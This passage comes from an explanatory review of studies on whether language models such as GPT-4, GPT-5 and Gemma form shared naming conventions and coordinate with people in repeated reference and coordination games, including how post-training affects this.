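The test was less sensitive for GPT-5 than for people. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so any two of them would nearly always share some wording. When Wang and colleagues measured the amount of shared wording instead, the real GPT-5 pairs shared slightly more than the artificial ones in the middle of the game, so GPT-5 may have adapted to its partner a little. GPT-5's games were also short, and each figure came up less than twice on average, compared with almost four times for people.

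Copies of GPT-5 started at 56% in the students' tangram game and needed practice, but here GPT-5 succeeded in 95% of rounds without much adaptation. Some figures in this game differed in colour, which makes them easier to describe, and the researchers had set GPT-5 to reason at length, so a good first description was often enough.

If one GPT-5 copy replaced another in the middle of one of these games, little would probably be lost, because GPT-5 seems to bring its own way of describing figures rather than develop one with its partner. This could help people, since what they learn about how GPT-5 describes figures should still be useful in their next conversation with it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

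### Taking turns with GPT-4

Some conventions also settle who gets their way. In one version of the Battle of the Sexes, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7 if both choose football. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. People who play this game repeatedly often alternate between football and ballet, so each gets the better result half the time.

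In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a game with a simple program that alternated between the options. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so they chose the same option in only half the rounds. GPT-4 scored 50 points and the program scored 35. If GPT-4 had alternated too, each would have scored 85. The result was the same when the researchers renamed the options, changed their order or presented the game as a joint project.

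GPT-4 recognised the convention, and its first problem was acting on it. When asked to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round on, and as an observer of the same game it was right from the third. In an earlier version of the paper, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-4 began to alternate from the sixth round if it had to predict the program's move before each choice.

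GPT-4's fixed choice of football also shows a weakness in the case for a steady partner. Someone who learns the pattern can go along with it and score 70 over ten rounds, while GPT-4 scores 100. The total of 170 is as high as with turn-taking, so you couldn't tell from the team's score that the person gets the smaller share every round.

The published paper also includes games with people, who coordinated more successfully with the version of GPT-4 that made predictions first and were more likely to think it was human. Shapira and colleagues, who reused data from these games, report that 195 people played against strategies computed in advance from GPT-4. The games may therefore be better evidence of how people respond to GPT-4's typical behaviour than of how it adapts to a particular person.

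Newer models have done better at this game with each other. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end of the repeated game and GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained mostly uncoordinated. Claude already tended to match in the first round, so its coordination may come more from similar starting habits than from learning during the game.

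### Mixed pairs that succeed

People and language models can develop a shared vocabulary. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) builds on an experiment in which language models learned an artificial language and used it repeatedly in a reference game. Their languages became more structured, and the models understood each other better. The 2025 paper added people and reports that every kind of pair, including a person with a model, developed a vocabulary that allowed reliable communication. The mixed pairs' vocabularies were closer to those of human pairs than to those of model pairs.

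An artificial language may help people and models settle on shared conventions because neither starts with a preferred name for anything. In the tangram game, a person and GPT-5 each start with their own way of describing a figure, and one of them has to give theirs up.

Mixed pairs have also succeeded with real words. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) introduced a game in which a speaker describes an everyday item, such as a dustpan, without naming it, and a listener chooses from four written words. The speakers were 200 people who had not been told that their listener, GPT-4o, was a model. Their messages became shorter and more consistent, and GPT-4o chose correctly more often as the game went on.

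These figures leave out the 35.5% of speakers who changed their wording most. Hua and colleagues believe these speakers misread the instructions, but excluding them makes human speakers look more consistent than they were. Even so, most speakers formed conventions with a model that only had to listen. The items were familiar words, which a person and a model probably understand in much the same way. This fits the idea that mixed pairs struggle with tangrams because the two partners interpret the shapes differently.

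### Training a model to say less

Hua and colleagues also trained models to form conventions as speakers. Before this training, all four models they tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) failed to become more efficient, and often wrote longer messages as the game went on. The researchers then searched the scripts of 2,000 television episodes for things that characters mention repeatedly, usually with a shorter name the second time. From these they built two kinds of training pair:

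- When something came up again, the preferred line used the shorter name and the rejected line repeated the original description.
- When something came up for the first time, the preferred line kept the full description and the rejected line used the later short name.

The second kind keeps the model from using shorthand that its partner hasn't had a chance to learn. The model also learned to write a special marker before each repeated mention, which helped it treat first and later mentions differently.

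Over six repetitions of the word game, Gemma's messages shrank from 42.1 characters to 31.0 and Llama's from 48.4 to 41.6. Human speakers ended with much shorter messages, at 17.3 characters. Gemma's and Llama's accuracy also rose, ending close to that of the original models, and their scores on a test of general ability hardly changed. The listener in the models' games was another model, GPT-4o-mini, so these results don't show how well people would have understood the messages.

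Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested human listeners in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. For training, one copy of Gemma 3 described pictures to another in simulated games. The speaker wrote four descriptions of each target, and training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood over longer descriptions and any that failed.

People then played 20 rounds as listeners, choosing from four pictures each time. With photographs, the trained model shortened its messages by 41% over the game, while its success rate rose by 16%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and its success rate rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition, people also responded 52% faster to descriptions of photographs and 35% faster to descriptions of tangrams.

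Rewarding both success and brevity mattered. People understood a model trained for success alone even better, but its messages were much longer and people spent more time on them. Training for brevity alone brought accuracy close to chance in tests with a simulated listener. Long descriptions can therefore be reasonable for a partner who wants to avoid mistakes and doesn't mind the extra reading.

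The tangram results also bear on the mismatch explanation. At first, Gemma couldn't describe the figures distinctly enough to play, so Vaduguru and colleagues adjusted the part of the model that processes images, using descriptions people had written. These could teach Gemma what people tend to see in a tangram, which GPT-5 seemed not to know, but they couldn't teach it how people shorten names, because they came from single exchanges. Gemma was always the speaker, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have picked up names that a person proposed.

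### Who adapts to whom

When a model doesn't adopt a person's convention, the person may adopt the model's. Zeng and colleagues describe a puzzle game by Poelitz and colleagues (2026) in which people adopted GPT-4.1's terms more often than it adopted theirs. GPT-4.1 also failed to correct its assumptions after people pointed out mistakes. A person and a model can therefore agree on terms even when the person does most of the adjusting.

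In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) had people play a cooperative game in which two players try to arrive at the same word. People changed their strategies when their partner was a language model, whether or not they knew it was one, so they were evidently responding at least partly to how it behaved. An earlier version of the paper reports that people used more self-referential language with models, and that their beliefs about their partner also affected how they adapted.

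Models adapt to some features of a conversation. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave copies of GPT-4o different styles of speech and had them discuss what makes a good day. In 124 conversations, the partners' grammar became more alike, about as much as people's grammar did in recorded telephone calls. The change was gradual and continued throughout the conversation.

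Matching grammar is much easier than agreeing on names. A model can copy the length and structure of a person's sentences without identifying what the person means by "the skater". Similarly, the humanlike prompt for GPT-5 brought the model's style close to people's, but most of the misunderstandings remained.

### Whether post-training is the cause

None of these experiments shows that post-training is the reason people and models fail to settle on conventions. Jones and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues tested only finished models, and earlier versions of those models might have had the same trouble. Vaduguru and colleagues tested an ordinary post-trained version of Gemma 3, which described photographs well but did not shorten its messages or keep to the same words. However, they compared it with a base model that had received their special training, not with the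 untouched base model.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) come closer to the right comparison in *Do language models accommodate their users?* They tested eight Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models in both base and post-trained versions. Each one wrote replies to existing dialogues from radio interviews, films and everyday conversations. The researchers then compared how closely the model's reply and the original speaker's reply matched the previous speaker's style.

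Models often copied more than people did. In 38 of 48 comparisons, they reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words, and in 30 they matched the length of the previous turn significantly more closely. Post-trained versions generally copied less than base versions, except that they repeated more names of people and places.

Base models often copied too much, so the reduction in copying after post-training tended to bring them closer to human behaviour, even though it could look like a loss of adaptability. Blevins and colleagues suggest that post-training encourages models to add new information instead of repeating what is already in the dialogue. The dialogues were fixed in advance, so the other speaker couldn't react to the model and the two couldn't develop a convention.

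A direct test would be to have people play a repeated reference game with the same model before and after post-training. A fair comparison would be hard because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. Vaduguru and colleagues had to show their base model part of a sample game before it would play properly, and both versions in this test would need the same help.

The answer may also have changed since these experiments. The newest model in them is GPT-5.5, which Zeng and colleagues tested only with copies of itself in June 2026. The newest model to play a repeated reference game with people is GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off.
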